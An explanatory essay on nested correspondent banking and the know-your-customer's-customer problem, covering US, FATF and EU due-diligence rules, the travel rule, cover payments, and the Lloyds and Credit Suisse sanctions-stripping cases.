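# Nested correspondent banking and the know-your-customer's-customer problem

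## How a payment passes through banks that do not know the customer

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) holds an account for another (the respondent) and makes payments through it. The respondent is the correspondent's direct customer. Importers, charities and migrants who send money home all rely on such accounts, and a large international bank typically acts as correspondent for thousands of others, according to FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016). FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, is the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering.

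A respondent can also let other banks use its account. Bankers call this nested or downstream banking, and a bank that can reach the correspondent only in this way is a nested bank. Two banks then stand between the correspondent and the person whose money it moves. Since the late 1990s, regulators and banks have argued over how much the correspondent should find out about that person, a question known as "know your customer's customer", or KYCC.

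### Why a bank needs an account at another bank

Banks in one country usually settle with each other through accounts at their central bank. Bits on Blocks' *A Gentle Introduction to Interbank Payment Systems* (2017) explains that only some banks, called clearing banks, have these accounts, and the rest have to go through a clearing bank.

The same difficulty is greater with foreign currency, where one account in a bank's name holds the money of many people. A Singapore bank without a British licence keeps a sterling account at a big bank in Britain and uses it as what Bits on Blocks calls a "mega-account" for all its customers' sterling. Dollars work the same way. Mondaq's *An update on foreign correspondent banking* notes that a foreign bank with no branch or subsidiary in the United States needs a correspondent to clear its dollar payments.

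The two banks have different names for that account. In an example from Societe Generale's *Correspondent banking*, a French bank that opens a yen account in Japan calls it a nostro ("ours"). The bank that holds the account calls it a vostro ("yours"). The owner of a nostro also keeps its own running record of the balance, which accountants call a mirror account.

Small banks often have no correspondent account of their own. An account costs money to maintain, and a bank with few foreign payments may not send enough of them to justify the expense, according to Probershteyn (2026), in *Inside downstream correspondent banking*. Such a bank uses a neighbouring bank's account instead. *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022), by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks that writes standards on financial crime, gives an ordinary, legitimate example in which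 a regional savings bank provides correspondent services to the local savings banks in its area.

### A payment of $40,000

Suppose a firm outside the United States imports machine parts and owes $40,000 to an American supplier. The firm keeps its account at a small local bank. That bank has no account in New York, but it keeps dollars at a larger bank in the region, and the larger bank keeps dollars at a correspondent in New York. The supplier uses a different American bank. To keep the sums simple, the firm already holds dollars and nobody charges a fee.

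The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks, traces a payment through three banks, entry by entry, in *Correspondent banking* (2016). With a fourth bank in the chain, the entries for the $40,000 are as follows.

| Bank | Change in the customer's account | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| Nested bank | Firm's account: down $40,000 | Mirror account of its dollars at the respondent: down $40,000 |
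| Respondent bank | Nested bank's account: down $40,000 | Mirror account of its dollars in New York: down $40,000 |
| Correspondent bank | Respondent's account: down $40,000 | Its balance in the US payment system: down $40,000 |
| Supplier's bank | Supplier's account: up $40,000 | Its balance in the US payment system: up $40,000 |

Each bank changes its own books and sends the next one a payment message with instructions, so no money physically crosses a border. If the supplier banked with the New York correspondent, the correspondent would move $40,000 from the respondent's account to the supplier's without using the payment system.

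The third row matters most here because the account debited in New York belongs to the respondent. Neither the firm nor its bank has an account there, and if the respondent sends five hundred payments that day, all five hundred come out of the same balance. The New York bank sees only the information about the firm that banks earlier in the chain put in the payment message.

### Ordinary, nested and payable-through accounts

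The firm could reach the same New York account by other routes, and the route decides how far away it stands.

In ordinary correspondent banking, the firm is the respondent's own customer and cannot use the New York account directly. It instructs the respondent, which instructs the correspondent in New York. The correspondent's direct customer is therefore the bank that opened the firm's account and checked its documents.

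A nested relationship, as in the example, adds another bank to the chain, and the correspondent may not know which bank it is. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes guidelines for bank supervisors, wants respondents to disclose whether their accounts include nested relationships, but a footnote in its *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026) adds that this does not require a list of them. The New York correspondent can therefore know that the respondent clears payments for other banks and still see this bank's name for the first time in a payment message.

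Some respondents do not disclose nesting. FATF expects correspondents to have ways of detecting it, and the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for American bank examiners gives the signs to look for. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions* mentions payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business, in volumes well above what the correspondent expected. Such payment patterns can show that someone else is using the account long before they identify the user.

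A payable-through account is a correspondent account that the respondent's own customers can use directly. The respondent gives these customers cheques drawn on its US account, and each customer becomes a signatory. In the example, the firm would write a cheque for $40,000 and post it to the supplier. One account can have several hundred or even thousands of users, according to FFIEC's *Payable Through Accounts*, and a user can sometimes subdivide its share among other people. FFIEC also describes US banks that ask for little more than a copy of each user's signature card and then process thousands of cheques.

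Regulators are stricter about payable-through accounts than about nesting. The FFIEC expects American banks to be able to identify the ultimate users of a payable-through account and to have, or be able to get, substantially the same information about them as about direct customers. No comparable expectation covers the customers of a nested bank. The distinction depends on who gives the order in New York, and it makes some sense, because the holder of a chequebook can make a payment without the respondent checking it first. Either way, the firm's $40,000 reaches the supplier through an account that the firm does not own.

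### What a bank finds out about its own customer

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, using FATF's definition, describes money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. If fraudsters owned the importing firm, the $40,000 could be stolen money. They could use it to buy machine parts from a supplier who might suspect nothing, then resell the parts with clean invoices.

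Customer due diligence is how a bank tries to avoid unknowingly taking part in this. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity from reliable, independent documents. It finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer (the "beneficial owners") and what the account is for. It uses the answers to work out what normal activity looks like, so that it can spot unusual payments. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lets a bank accept a customer's written declaration about ownership but warns against relying on it alone.

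Know-your-customer's-customer (KYCC) checks would extend due diligence to a respondent bank's customers. FATF states that its standards require due diligence on the respondent but not on each of its customers, and FFIEC finds no general requirement for KYCC in American regulations. Yet some of the banks that CPMI interviewed believed they had to do these checks, but were unsure when and in how much detail.

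### What each bank knows about the firm

Under this division of labour, the four banks hold very different files on the $40,000 payment. The table assumes that every bank does its job.

| Bank | The firm | Its owners | The purpose of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested bank | Has verified its identity and sees its whole account history | Has identified them | Can ask for the invoice and compare it with the firm's usual trade |
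| Respondent bank | Has the details in the payment message | Knows nothing unless it asks the nested bank | Has any reference in the message |
| Correspondent bank | Has the details that the respondent passed on | Knows nothing unless it asks the respondent, which must ask the nested bank | Has any reference that the respondent passed on |
| Supplier's bank | Has the details that reached it | Knows nothing | Can ask its own customer, the supplier |

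By contrast, the New York bank should know a good deal about the respondent, including its owners, its markets, and the quality of its supervisor and controls. This helps the New York bank judge whether the respondent is likely to choose its customers carefully, but not whether this particular firm is honest.

A correspondent does not know the customer behind a payment, so it may have to request information from the respondent when its monitoring system flags the payment. According to FATF, such a request might cover, among other things, how long the customer has held the account, who its beneficial owners are, where its funds come from, what goods the parties are exchanging and why the transaction makes sense. A bank that had opened the customer's account would already have much of this information on file.

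In practice, according to FATF, the correspondent asks about a transaction after it is complete, when the supplier already has its $40,000. The question goes from New York to the respondent, then to the nested bank and perhaps to the firm. The answer returns through the same banks, and either can shorten it before passing it on.

### Exposure without information

The bank with the most legal exposure knows the least about the customer, and the bank that has the information may gain from withholding it.

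The correspondent in New York is the most exposed to penalties because American authorities can reach it directly. FFIEC warns that a bank may face criminal and civil fines, forfeiture and damage to its reputation if criminals misuse its payable-through accounts. The Wolfsberg Group, whose members are themselves large correspondents, acknowledges that control failures in this business have led to significant penalties. The nested bank answers first to its home supervisor, who may be strict or may do little checking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes clear that each bank is formally responsible for checking its own customers, but the correspondent must still monitor the account and report suspicious activity, even though it has the least information about the customers of any bank in the chain.

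The nested bank earns money from the firm, and the respondent earns money from the nested bank. Either may lose that income if the New York bank becomes alarmed. A frank answer to a request for information ("we have never established who owns this company") could end the relationship, while a vague one might satisfy a busy analyst. Even if no one in the chain is a crook, a bank may prefer not to look closely at a profitable customer, and it can then truthfully report that it has found nothing.

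A respondent that answers late or incompletely does, however, risk a suspicious transaction report and a review of its own account. FATF describes respondents that close their riskiest customers' accounts to keep their correspondents, since losing access to dollars would hurt a bank far more than losing one importer. But the threat works only when the correspondent can tell a bad answer from a good one, and it usually has no independent information about the owners of a firm two banks away.

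Probershteyn, who oversees risk controls in Deutsche Bank's business with other banks, is more optimistic about the chain. He accepts that extra layers can reduce what the correspondent sees, but argues that in a properly run chain the nested bank, the respondent, the correspondent and the receiving bank each check the same payment. He calls this "strength upon strength". His view calls for some caution because Deutsche Bank is itself a correspondent, but part of the argument holds. Four banks that compare a name with a sanctions list are more likely to find a match than one, and a correspondent can notice patterns across many respondents that no local bank could see.

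The argument is weaker for the firm's ownership, because three of the four banks rely on what the first one recorded. If that nested bank accepted a false owner or entered the name of a front company, the later banks will pass the payment, however carefully they screen that name.

The same structure arises when AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and work with some independence, pass work to one another. The last agent deals only with the agent before it, and the person or organisation the task is for may be several hand-offs away. The company that runs the last agent may have to answer for what it does, but the operators of earlier agents hold most of what the company could learn about that person or organisation, and they may prefer not to share it.

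## The Senate inquiry of 2001 and the duties that followed

In the 1990s, American banks generally took a foreign banking licence as proof that its holder was in good standing. They assumed that governments supervised the banks they licensed and that those banks knew their own customers. The *Report on Correspondent Banking* (Minority Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2001) describes this as the prevailing principle among US banks and presents ten case histories in which it failed. The staff worked for the subcommittee's Democratic members, led by Senator Carl Levin.

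A licence was often weaker evidence of supervision than the banks assumed. The investigators cite estimates that nearly 60 jurisdictions had licensed about 4,000 offshore banks by the end of 1998. An offshore bank is barred from dealing with citizens of the country that licenses it, or from using the local currency. The country earns money from the licence and has little reason to supervise a bank whose customers all live elsewhere. It also attracts more owners if it makes few demands on them.

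American banks looked closely at some respondents, but mainly to protect their own money. Before a US bank lent to a foreign bank, it usually examined the borrower's management, finances and reputation. It usually skipped this examination if the foreign bank wanted only wire transfers or cheque clearing, which earned fees without the risk of an unpaid loan. The riskiest foreign banks seldom received credit, so they received the least scrutiny.

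### The Bank of New York affair

In August 1999, American newspapers reported that investigators were tracing billions of dollars moved from Russia through accounts at the Bank of New York, one of the largest US correspondent banks. Peter Berlin, a businessman, had opened the accounts for small companies, including one called Benex. His wife, Lucy Edwards, worked in London as a vice-president of the bank. The couple pleaded guilty to money laundering and other charges in February 2000.

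About $7 billion had gone through the accounts between 1996 and 1999, much of it for Russian businesses that wanted to avoid customs duties and taxes at home. Although these were formally company accounts rather than correspondent accounts, bankers in Moscow used them to make payments for their own customers, sending the orders with software that the Bank of New York had supplied. In 2005 the bank agreed to pay $38 million to settle criminal investigations into this affair and an unrelated fraud.

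Other banks had already reduced their relationships with Russian banks. In 1995, seven of the banks that the Minority Staff later surveyed had between 52 and 282 such relationships each. By 2000, the five banks with the most had between 40 and 84 each. The investigators link the fall to the scandal, although Russia's 1998 financial crisis had also put many of its banks out of business.

### How the Senate investigators worked

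The investigators began with US indictments and court filings that mentioned money laundering through a US correspondent account. They identified the foreign and US banks involved and traced how each account came to be used for laundering. They subpoenaed documents from US banks and conducted hundreds of interviews, including one with a former owner of a Cayman Islands bank who had pleaded guilty to money laundering and explained how his bank had done it.

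The Senate investigators started from criminal cases, so their case histories show how nested access worked but not how common it was. They warn that the banks and countries they examined were not necessarily the worst.

Their survey gives a better idea of ordinary practice. In February 2000 Levin sent 18 questions to 20 banks, half of them American and half foreign banks with business in the United States. All replied, although one said it did no correspondent banking in the country. Three quarters had more than a thousand correspondent relationships, and the busiest American bank processed almost a million wire transfers a day.

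Few people watched over these relationships. One American bank had 31 managers for 2,975 of them, an average of 96 each. Nine banks made the relationship manager responsible for checking the accounts every month. A manager with 96 respondents would have to review four or five of them every working day, while also working to keep them as customers.

All the banks said they obtained an applicant's financial statements and assessed its creditworthiness. All but two said they verified its licence and checked that it had a fixed office in the country that issued it. Only six asked American regulators about the applicant. Most banks treated their procedures as discretionary, and few had written any specifically for correspondent accounts.

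Some of the answers were wrong. One bank had said in an interview that it would never open an account for a bank in Vanuatu, then reported a longstanding relationship there. Two others replied that their policy was to refuse offshore banks or shell banks, which are banks with no physical presence in any country. When the investigators showed them that they already had such customers, both rewrote their answers. The people who completed the survey probably did not know which banks their own institution served, and may not have intended to mislead anyone.

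The banks' records of suspicious activity are hard to interpret because differences between them may reflect the banks' customers or how hard each bank looked, and the survey doesn't provide enough information to separate the two. Of the seventeen banks that could say whether they had noticed possible money laundering by a correspondent client between 1995 and 1999, seven had noticed none. One bank had filed 564 suspicious activity reports about sequential travellers' cheques and money orders.

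### How a bank in an Irish home reached New York

The investigators single out two failures in US banks' due diligence. The banks applied light scrutiny to respondents that did not borrow, and they rarely asked whether a respondent let other foreign banks use its account.

Hanover Bank, for example, held an offshore licence from Antigua and Barbuda but operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland, with no regular paid staff. It had no US correspondent account in its own name, but had access to the US banking system through Standard Bank (Jersey) Ltd., which had an account at Harris Bank International in New York.

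A wire transfer from an American to a Hanover customer would go through these steps:

1. The sender's bank pays Harris Bank International, so the transfer runs between two banks in the United States.
2. Harris adds the money to Standard Bank (Jersey)'s account.
3. Standard Bank (Jersey) adds the same amount to Hanover's account on its own books.
4. Hanover records in its ledger that the customer has the money.

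Harris's direct customer was the bank in Jersey. If Harris had checked that bank's licence, office and financial statements, as most of the surveyed banks said they did with applicants, it would have learned nothing about Hanover.

Harris could not have relied on Hanover's supervisors either. The Irish authorities did not know the bank had any connection with Ireland, and the Antiguan regulators did not travel there to examine it. Both steps of the 1990s assumption failed here, because the licence had not led to supervision and the correspondent had no direct relationship with the licence holder.

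Other banks used the same method on a larger scale. American International Bank, an offshore bank in Antigua, had accounts at Bank of America and Chase Manhattan, among others. Caribbean American Bank, a shell bank run from the offices of an Antiguan administrative firm, reached the United States through American International's correspondent accounts. The investigators also describe an offshore bank that let at least half a dozen shell banks use its US accounts. Several correspondents first learned from the investigators that they were handling payments for banks they had never heard of. One correspondent had already discovered by chance that a foreign bank it would have refused as a customer was using a respondent's account.

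In one type of fraud that relied on such access, people seeking a loan had to wire a large advance fee to a bank's US correspondent account, but never received the loan. The payment stayed inside the United States until it reached that account. Offshore banks told the investigators that they preferred this because they believed transfers between American banks attracted less scrutiny than transfers to an offshore country.

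Every foreign bank that the investigators interviewed said it could not function without a correspondent account. American law could therefore reach these banks by regulating the US banks that held their accounts, without the cooperation of the countries that had licensed them.

International Information Programs (2001), a US government news service, quoted Levin as saying that the American banks "were, at best, asleep at the switch". Many of the banks replied that they had already tightened their controls, according to *US Senate Investigators Target Money Laundering In Securities Industry*. This claim has some support, since Republic National Bank of New York had required a written analysis of every new respondent since the end of 1998, including its management and its own due diligence policies. The Minority Staff nevertheless considered most such efforts recent and far from industry-wide.

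Regulators were also partly responsible. *Lax Oversight of Banks Aids Money Laundering*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that they had pushed banks for years to control laundering through individual accounts but had not applied similar standards to correspondent banking. At a hearing in March 2001, Senator Carl Levin said that, as a result, criminals could do indirectly, through a foreign bank's account, what they could not readily do in person (*Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2001).

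### A ban on shell banks and a power to demand records

When the report appeared, Levin said he would propose a ban on accounts for shell banks and stricter checks on offshore banks. Congress adopted both in October 2001 in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed after the attacks of 11 September.

Section 313 of the Act prohibits US banks from holding correspondent accounts for foreign shell banks, which are banks with no physical presence in any country. To have a physical presence, a bank needs a fixed address in a country where it is authorized to do banking business, at least one full-time employee, operating records at that address, and a banking authority that can inspect it. The prohibition exempts a bank without an office of its own if it belongs to a supervised banking group that has one.

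The section also covers nested access by requiring a US bank to take reasonable steps to ensure that a respondent does not use its account to serve a shell bank indirectly. This requirement applies to every foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States, whatever its licence or country.

US banks usually comply by having the respondent sign a US Treasury form certifying that it is not a shell bank and does not let shell banks use the account. The respondent renews this certificate at least every three years. A US bank that holds a valid certificate is treated as having complied, unless it knows or has reason to suspect that the contents are wrong. The form is an attestation (a party's own signed statement about its controls or customers), and the respondent that signs it may earn fees from a shell bank it is supposed to exclude.

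Hanover would have failed the test of physical presence. Under today's rules, Harris would need a certificate from Standard Bank (Jersey), and Standard would have to end its dollar service to Hanover or sign a false statement. But Hanover's owner could have rented an office in Antigua, moved the records there and hired a clerk. If the Antiguan authorities could inspect the office, Hanover would no longer be a shell bank, although its customers and their money might be the same.

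Section 319(b) allows the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General to subpoena any foreign bank with a US correspondent account for records about that account, even records held abroad. The foreign bank must name a person in the United States who will accept such subpoenas. The US bank must keep that person's name and address on file, along with a record of who owns the foreign bank. If the foreign bank neither obeys nor contests the subpoena, the US bank must end the relationship within ten business days of receiving written notice from the government.

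Congress widened this power in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The government can now demand records of any account at the foreign bank if they concern certain investigations, such as a federal criminal case. It can therefore demand records of a nested bank's account at the respondent, but usually not the nested bank's files on its own customers. The nested bank holds those files, and it has no US account that would subject it to this kind of subpoena.

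### When a US bank must ask about nested banks

Section 312 contains the duty of due diligence. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, wrote the detailed rules, now at 31 CFR 1010.610. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Programs; Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* states the aim as policies and controls "reasonably designed to detect and report money laundering" through such foreign accounts. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Due Diligence" requirements*, the general duties applied to new accounts from 5 July 2006 and to existing ones from 2 October that year. FinCEN did not complete the rule on enhanced due diligence until August 2007, and the rule began to apply in February 2008, seven years after the Senate report.

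FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* distinguishes a general programme for all foreign financial institutions from enhanced procedures for certain foreign banks. Under the general programme, a US bank assesses the risk of each account by considering the respondent's business and markets, the account's purpose and expected activity, and the history of the relationship. According to the Financial Services Advisory Update (2006), the bank also considers what it can reasonably learn about the respondent's anti-money-laundering record, and the supervision in the country that licensed the respondent. It considers supervision in the home country of the respondent's owner too, where that information is reasonably available. The bank must then review the account periodically to see whether the activity fits what it has learned.

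That list of factors does not include nested banks. A careful bank will ask about them anyway, since the markets a respondent serves may include other banks. A bank that does not ask breaks no express term of the general rule, but an examiner might still fault its risk assessment.

The express duty to ask belongs to the enhanced procedures. These apply only if the respondent operates under one of three kinds of licence:

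- an offshore banking licence;
- a licence from a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative against money laundering, if the United States is a member of that body and agrees with the designation;
- a licence from a country that the Treasury has designated for special measures because of money laundering concerns (a power in section 311 of the same Act).

For these banks, the US correspondent must take reasonable steps to determine whether the respondent maintains correspondent accounts for other foreign banks that use the US account. If it does, the correspondent must take reasonable steps to obtain information to assess and reduce the risk, "including, as appropriate, the identity of those foreign banks". The correspondent must also monitor the account more closely and, where appropriate, obtain and consider information about the respondent's anti-money-laundering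 programme. If the respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the correspondent must identify everyone who owns 10 per cent or more.

In the statute, Congress told banks to take reasonable steps to find out whether a respondent served other foreign banks and, if so, to ascertain "the identity of those foreign banks and related due diligence information". Both the statute and FinCEN's rule qualify the collection of names with "as appropriate", so neither requires a full list in every case. The statute puts the names first, while the rule gives them as one example of the information that a bank might collect. A correspondent can therefore decide that a description is enough, perhaps the number of nested banks, their countries and the respondent's checks on them.

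There is a practical case for this flexibility. A correspondent learns little from a list of forty small savings banks in one well-supervised country, and someone has to keep the list up to date. But when the respondent is careless or the nested banks operate in high-risk countries, a description is a poor substitute for the names. The correspondent cannot screen an unnamed bank, search for news about it, or tell whether it has already refused that bank as a customer.

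The limit to three kinds of licence is harder to defend on the evidence of 2001. Licensing status did identify many of the worst cases, including American International Bank, whose offshore licence would bring it under the enhanced rule today. But it is a weaker guide to nesting. The New York correspondent looks at the respondent's licence, not the nested bank's, so a nested bank may be best hidden behind an ordinary bank in a respectable country.

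The rule also refers only to "other foreign banks". A respondent might sell dollar payments to currency exchange houses or payment companies, each with thousands of customers. FinCEN counts some such businesses as foreign financial institutions when they hold a US account directly, but the express question about nested banks does not cover them when they are a respondent's customers. The US bank may discover them only through its general assessment or the payments.

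If a US bank cannot perform the checks, its programme must specify when it will refuse or close the account, suspend transactions or file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN leaves the choice among these responses to the bank.

The framework has changed little since. In April 2026, CustomsMobile's *Special Standards of Diligence; Prohibitions; and Special Measures* still listed one section on due diligence for correspondent accounts and another on the ban on shell banks and the records of foreign banks' owners and the agents who accept legal papers for those banks.

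### Extra duties for payable-through accounts

The Minority Staff reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, had identified payable-through accounts as a high money laundering risk in 1995, and that only six of the surveyed banks offered them in 2000.

Under the enhanced procedures, a US bank must, as appropriate, obtain information from the respondent about the identity of anyone who can direct transactions through the account. It must also ask about the sources and beneficial owner of the money in it. These duties require the correspondent to look past its direct customer to individual people.

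The rule covers customers who use the account directly or through a subaccount. A respondent can avoid the rule by receiving its customers' instructions and sending the payments itself, even if it approves every instruction automatically. The customers then have nearly the same access as before, but the correspondent no longer has an express duty to ask who they are.

### The international standard and the European rules

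FATF and its regional partners assess countries against FATF's Recommendation 13. Under this standard, a bank that opens a cross-border correspondent relationship should understand the respondent's business, reputation and supervision, and assess its anti-money-laundering controls. Senior managers should approve each new relationship, and the two banks should be clear about who is responsible for what.

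Recommendation 13 differs from the American rule in two ways. Its duties apply to cross-border respondents in general, not only those with suspect licences. Its text also does not require correspondents to ask about nested banks, except that they must satisfy themselves that respondents do not let shell banks use their accounts. FATF addressed other nested banks in its 2016 guidance.

For payable-through accounts, the correspondent should be satisfied that the respondent has done due diligence on the customers with direct access to the accounts and can supply the information on request. The respondent may keep the files, but an American bank under the enhanced procedures has to collect some of the information itself, though it too relies on the respondent to provide it.

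The European Union follows Recommendation 13 closely. Its current rules come from a 2015 directive, which each member state puts into national law. From 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will replace most of these national rules with a single text that applies directly. The duties will remain much the same, but a bank that ends a relationship under its anti-money-laundering policy will have to document the decision. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will also be able to issue recommendations about particular respondents outside the EU that raise serious concerns.

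The special European duties apply to respondents outside the EU. A German bank that clears payments for a bank in another member state does not automatically have to apply them, but it must do more than the normal checks if it judges the risk to be high. The EU's reasoning resembles the American assumption of the 1990s, except that EU countries share common rules and can hold one another to them. These rules do not guarantee equally good supervision in every member state.

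Nested banks appear more in European guidance than in the legislation. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervisors in the EU, lists nesting among the factors that may increase the risk of a correspondent relationship. A bank should take nesting into account, but how much it must find out depends on its own assessment and its supervisor.

| Rules | Respondents covered | Other banks behind the respondent | Customers with direct use of the account |
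|---|---|---|---|
| US, general duties and shell-bank ban | All foreign banks | Reasonable steps to keep shell banks out | No express duty in the general rule |
| US, enhanced procedures | Banks with one of three kinds of licence | Ask whether other foreign banks use the account; obtain their names "as appropriate" | Obtain information on who directs transactions and who owns the money |
| FATF Recommendation 13 | Cross-border respondents | Be satisfied that no shell bank uses the account | Be satisfied that the respondent has checked them and can supply the information |
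| EU regulation, from July 2027 | Respondents outside the EU | No relationship with a bank known to let shell banks use its accounts | Be satisfied that the respondent has checked them and can supply the information |

### How far down the chain a bank must look

None of these rules sets the number of steps down the chain that a correspondent must check. The American enhanced procedures cover the banks that hold accounts at the respondent. If one of those banks lets another bank use its account, the US correspondent has no express duty to ask about that other bank. It might still need to do so to "assess and mitigate" the risk, but that is a matter of judgement.

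In the earlier example, the importing firm's local bank reaches New York through a larger regional bank. If the regional bank has an ordinary licence from a country without any special designation, the New York correspondent must make sure that no shell bank uses the account. The local bank is not a shell bank, and the rule does not expressly require the correspondent to ask whether the local bank exists. If the regional bank has an offshore licence, the correspondent must ask about nested banks and may learn the local bank's name. In either case, the correspondent does not have to identify the importing firm's owners in advance.

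The New York bank must still monitor the account. According to the CFTC's *Due Diligence Measures for Certain Types of Accounts Involving Foreign Persons*, this duty is continuous and covers both known and suspected laundering. A correspondent that asks only what the express terms require may therefore satisfy them all and still miss something that an examiner, reviewing the payments later, thinks it should have noticed. The rule describes the necessary effort in words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", which the bank has to interpret before it knows which of its respondents' customers will turn out to be criminals.

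## Payment information that travels, and its removal

Due diligence rules require a correspondent to study the bank that sends it payments. Separate rules require the payment message to name the person who orders the payment (the originator) and usually the person who is to receive it (the beneficiary). If every bank passes these details on, a correspondent can check the names of other banks' customers against a sanctions list.

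### The American travel rule

Bankers call the requirement to keep this information with a payment the "travel rule". The US Treasury proposed an American version in August 1993 (Federal Register, 1995) and issued the final rule in 1995. Banks had to follow the accompanying record-keeping rules from 28 May 1996, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Funds Transfers*.

The Treasury wrote the rule mainly for investigators. Law enforcement agencies had complained that banks' records were incomplete or that banks could not produce them in time, according to FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010). For any transfer of $3,000 or more, the originator's bank must send on:

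- the originator's name and address, and the account number if there is one;
- the amount and the date;
- the identity of the originator's bank and of the beneficiary's bank;
- the beneficiary's name, address and account number, if the bank has received them.

An intermediary bank must pass on whatever it receives from this list, but it has no general duty to find anything missing. The beneficiary's bank has no duties under the travel rule, as FFIEC notes, although it must keep a record of the payment.

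FinCEN bars code names and pseudonyms in payment information, but a bank that holds a customer's mail may give its own address as long as it has the customer's true address on file. If a bank combines transfers from five customers of a money transmitter into one, it may name the transmitter as the originator. The transmitter must separately send the five names to the firm at the other end, so the banks in between may never see them.

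The importing firm's $40,000 is well above the threshold, but the American travel rule would do little to bring the firm's name to the New York correspondent. The rule binds only financial institutions within the United States, and both the firm's local bank and the larger regional bank are abroad. The correspondent must pass the name on if it receives it, but the rule does not oblige it to ask for a missing name.

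### FATF brings in the banks at the start of the chain

FATF took up the idea in October 2001 with Special Recommendation VII, the forerunner of today's Recommendation 16. FATF called on countries to require banks to include "accurate and meaningful" information about the originator (name, address and account number) and keep it with the transfer throughout the chain. Countries could exempt transfers below a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000.

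Each country applies the standard to its own banks, so the standard can cover the firm's local bank, which has checked the firm's documents. Every later bank copies what that bank wrote. Standard Chartered's *How correspondent banking can manage payment transparency, nesting and fintech risks* (2020) argues that the originator's bank should take the details from its own due diligence records, because asking the customer is not enough. The article also cites an estimate by SWIFT, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, that one in five payments on the network is nested. For many payments, then, at least two banks must copy the details correctly before the correspondent sees them.

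### Serial and cover payments

In a serial payment, the customer's details go from bank to bank along the same route as the money. The usual SWIFT message for this was the MT103. If each bank forwards these details in full, the New York correspondent receives the names of the firm and the supplier before it passes on the $40,000.

A cover payment sends the customer's details and the money by different routes. Suppose the supplier banks in Singapore, and its bank has a dollar account at the same New York correspondent as the regional bank. The regional bank sends an MT103 with the full details directly to the Singapore bank. In a separate message, an MT202, it instructs the New York correspondent to move $40,000 from the regional bank's account to the Singapore bank's. Banks used the MT202 for transfers between themselves, and it did not include the details of the customers at either end.

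| Step | Serial payment | Cover payment with MT202 | Cover payment with MT202 COV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bank to regional bank | MT103: firm, supplier, their banks, $40,000 | The same MT103 details | The same MT103 details |
| Regional bank to Singapore | No direct message | MT103: firm, supplier, their banks, $40,000 | The same MT103 details |
| Regional bank to New York | MT103: firm, supplier, their banks, $40,000 | MT202: the banks to debit and credit, $40,000 | MT202 COV: the banks to debit and credit, $40,000, firm, supplier |
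| New York to Singapore | MT103 and the money | The money and a confirmation | The money and a confirmation |

Banks used cover payments to avoid delays between time zones and reduce costs, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009). The Singapore bank could credit the supplier before the money arrived. But the New York bank could not check either customer against American sanctions lists, which might include names missing from the other countries' lists. The Committee also warned that a bank could choose this format to hide the names.

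The Wolfsberg Group and the Clearing House Association, an American banking body, pressed for a better format. SWIFT planned to introduce it in November 2009 as the MT202 COV, which must contain the originator and beneficiary details from the MT103. SWIFT's system rejects the message if a mandatory field is blank.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks not to delete or alter information, or choose a message format, to avoid detection. It expected intermediary banks to screen the newly visible names against the lists that applied in their country and to check after processing for fields with obviously meaningless contents. A plausible false name would pass both that check and SWIFT's check for blank fields.

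### Lloyds removes the names

The travel rule was written with criminal investigations in mind, but the best-documented cases of stripping concern economic sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. New York banks use automated filters to search payment messages for sanctioned countries, companies and people, but the filters cannot find names that were removed before the message arrived.

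When the United States tightened its sanctions on Iran in 1995, the British bank Lloyds TSB began processing its Iranian bank customers' outgoing dollar payments by hand. Staff removed the banks' names and deleted or abbreviated references to Iran, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with Lloyds. An internal guide included instructions to delete references to Sudan and Libya as well. Lloyds also used this service to attract Sudanese banks, assuring them that "we are used to handling these transactions in our dealings with the Iranians".

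The new FATF standard helped to end the manual editing. In 2002 some Lloyds staff raised concerns about the practice, and around July the bank stopped editing Iranian payments itself. Instead, it taught the Iranian banks to write messages that would pass the American filters. In April 2003 Lloyds' executive committee decided to stop manipulating messages, but some employees kept coaching customers. At least one said that they did it over the phone to keep it secret.

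Lloyds stopped clearing dollars for Iranian banks in November 2003. OFAC says the bank stopped stripping information from Sudanese payments in about August 2006, while prosecutors say it stopped in 2007.

In January 2009 Lloyds agreed to forfeit $350 million, half to the federal government and half to New York County. The Justice Department's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* puts the stripped transactions since 1995 at more than $350 million. OFAC's *Lloyds TSB Bank, plc, Settles Allegations of Violations* reports about $37 million in roughly 4,200 transfers, but it covers only apparent violations from June 2003 to August 2006.

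In 2006 the Manhattan District Attorney began to investigate links between the Iranian government and two organisations that owned an office building on Fifth Avenue. During that investigation, his staff found evidence of Lloyds' transfers. OFAC learned of the apparent violations in June 2007, after the District Attorney's office had put questions to British regulators. It did not credit Lloyds with reporting them voluntarily.

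### Credit Suisse takes over the customers

When Lloyds gave up its Iranian bank customers in 2003, nearly all of them moved to Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse made no effort to find out why they were leaving Lloyds, according to the Justice Department's *Factual Statement* (2009). Credit Suisse's Iranian dollar payments rose from about 49,000 in 2002 to nearly 200,000 in 2005.

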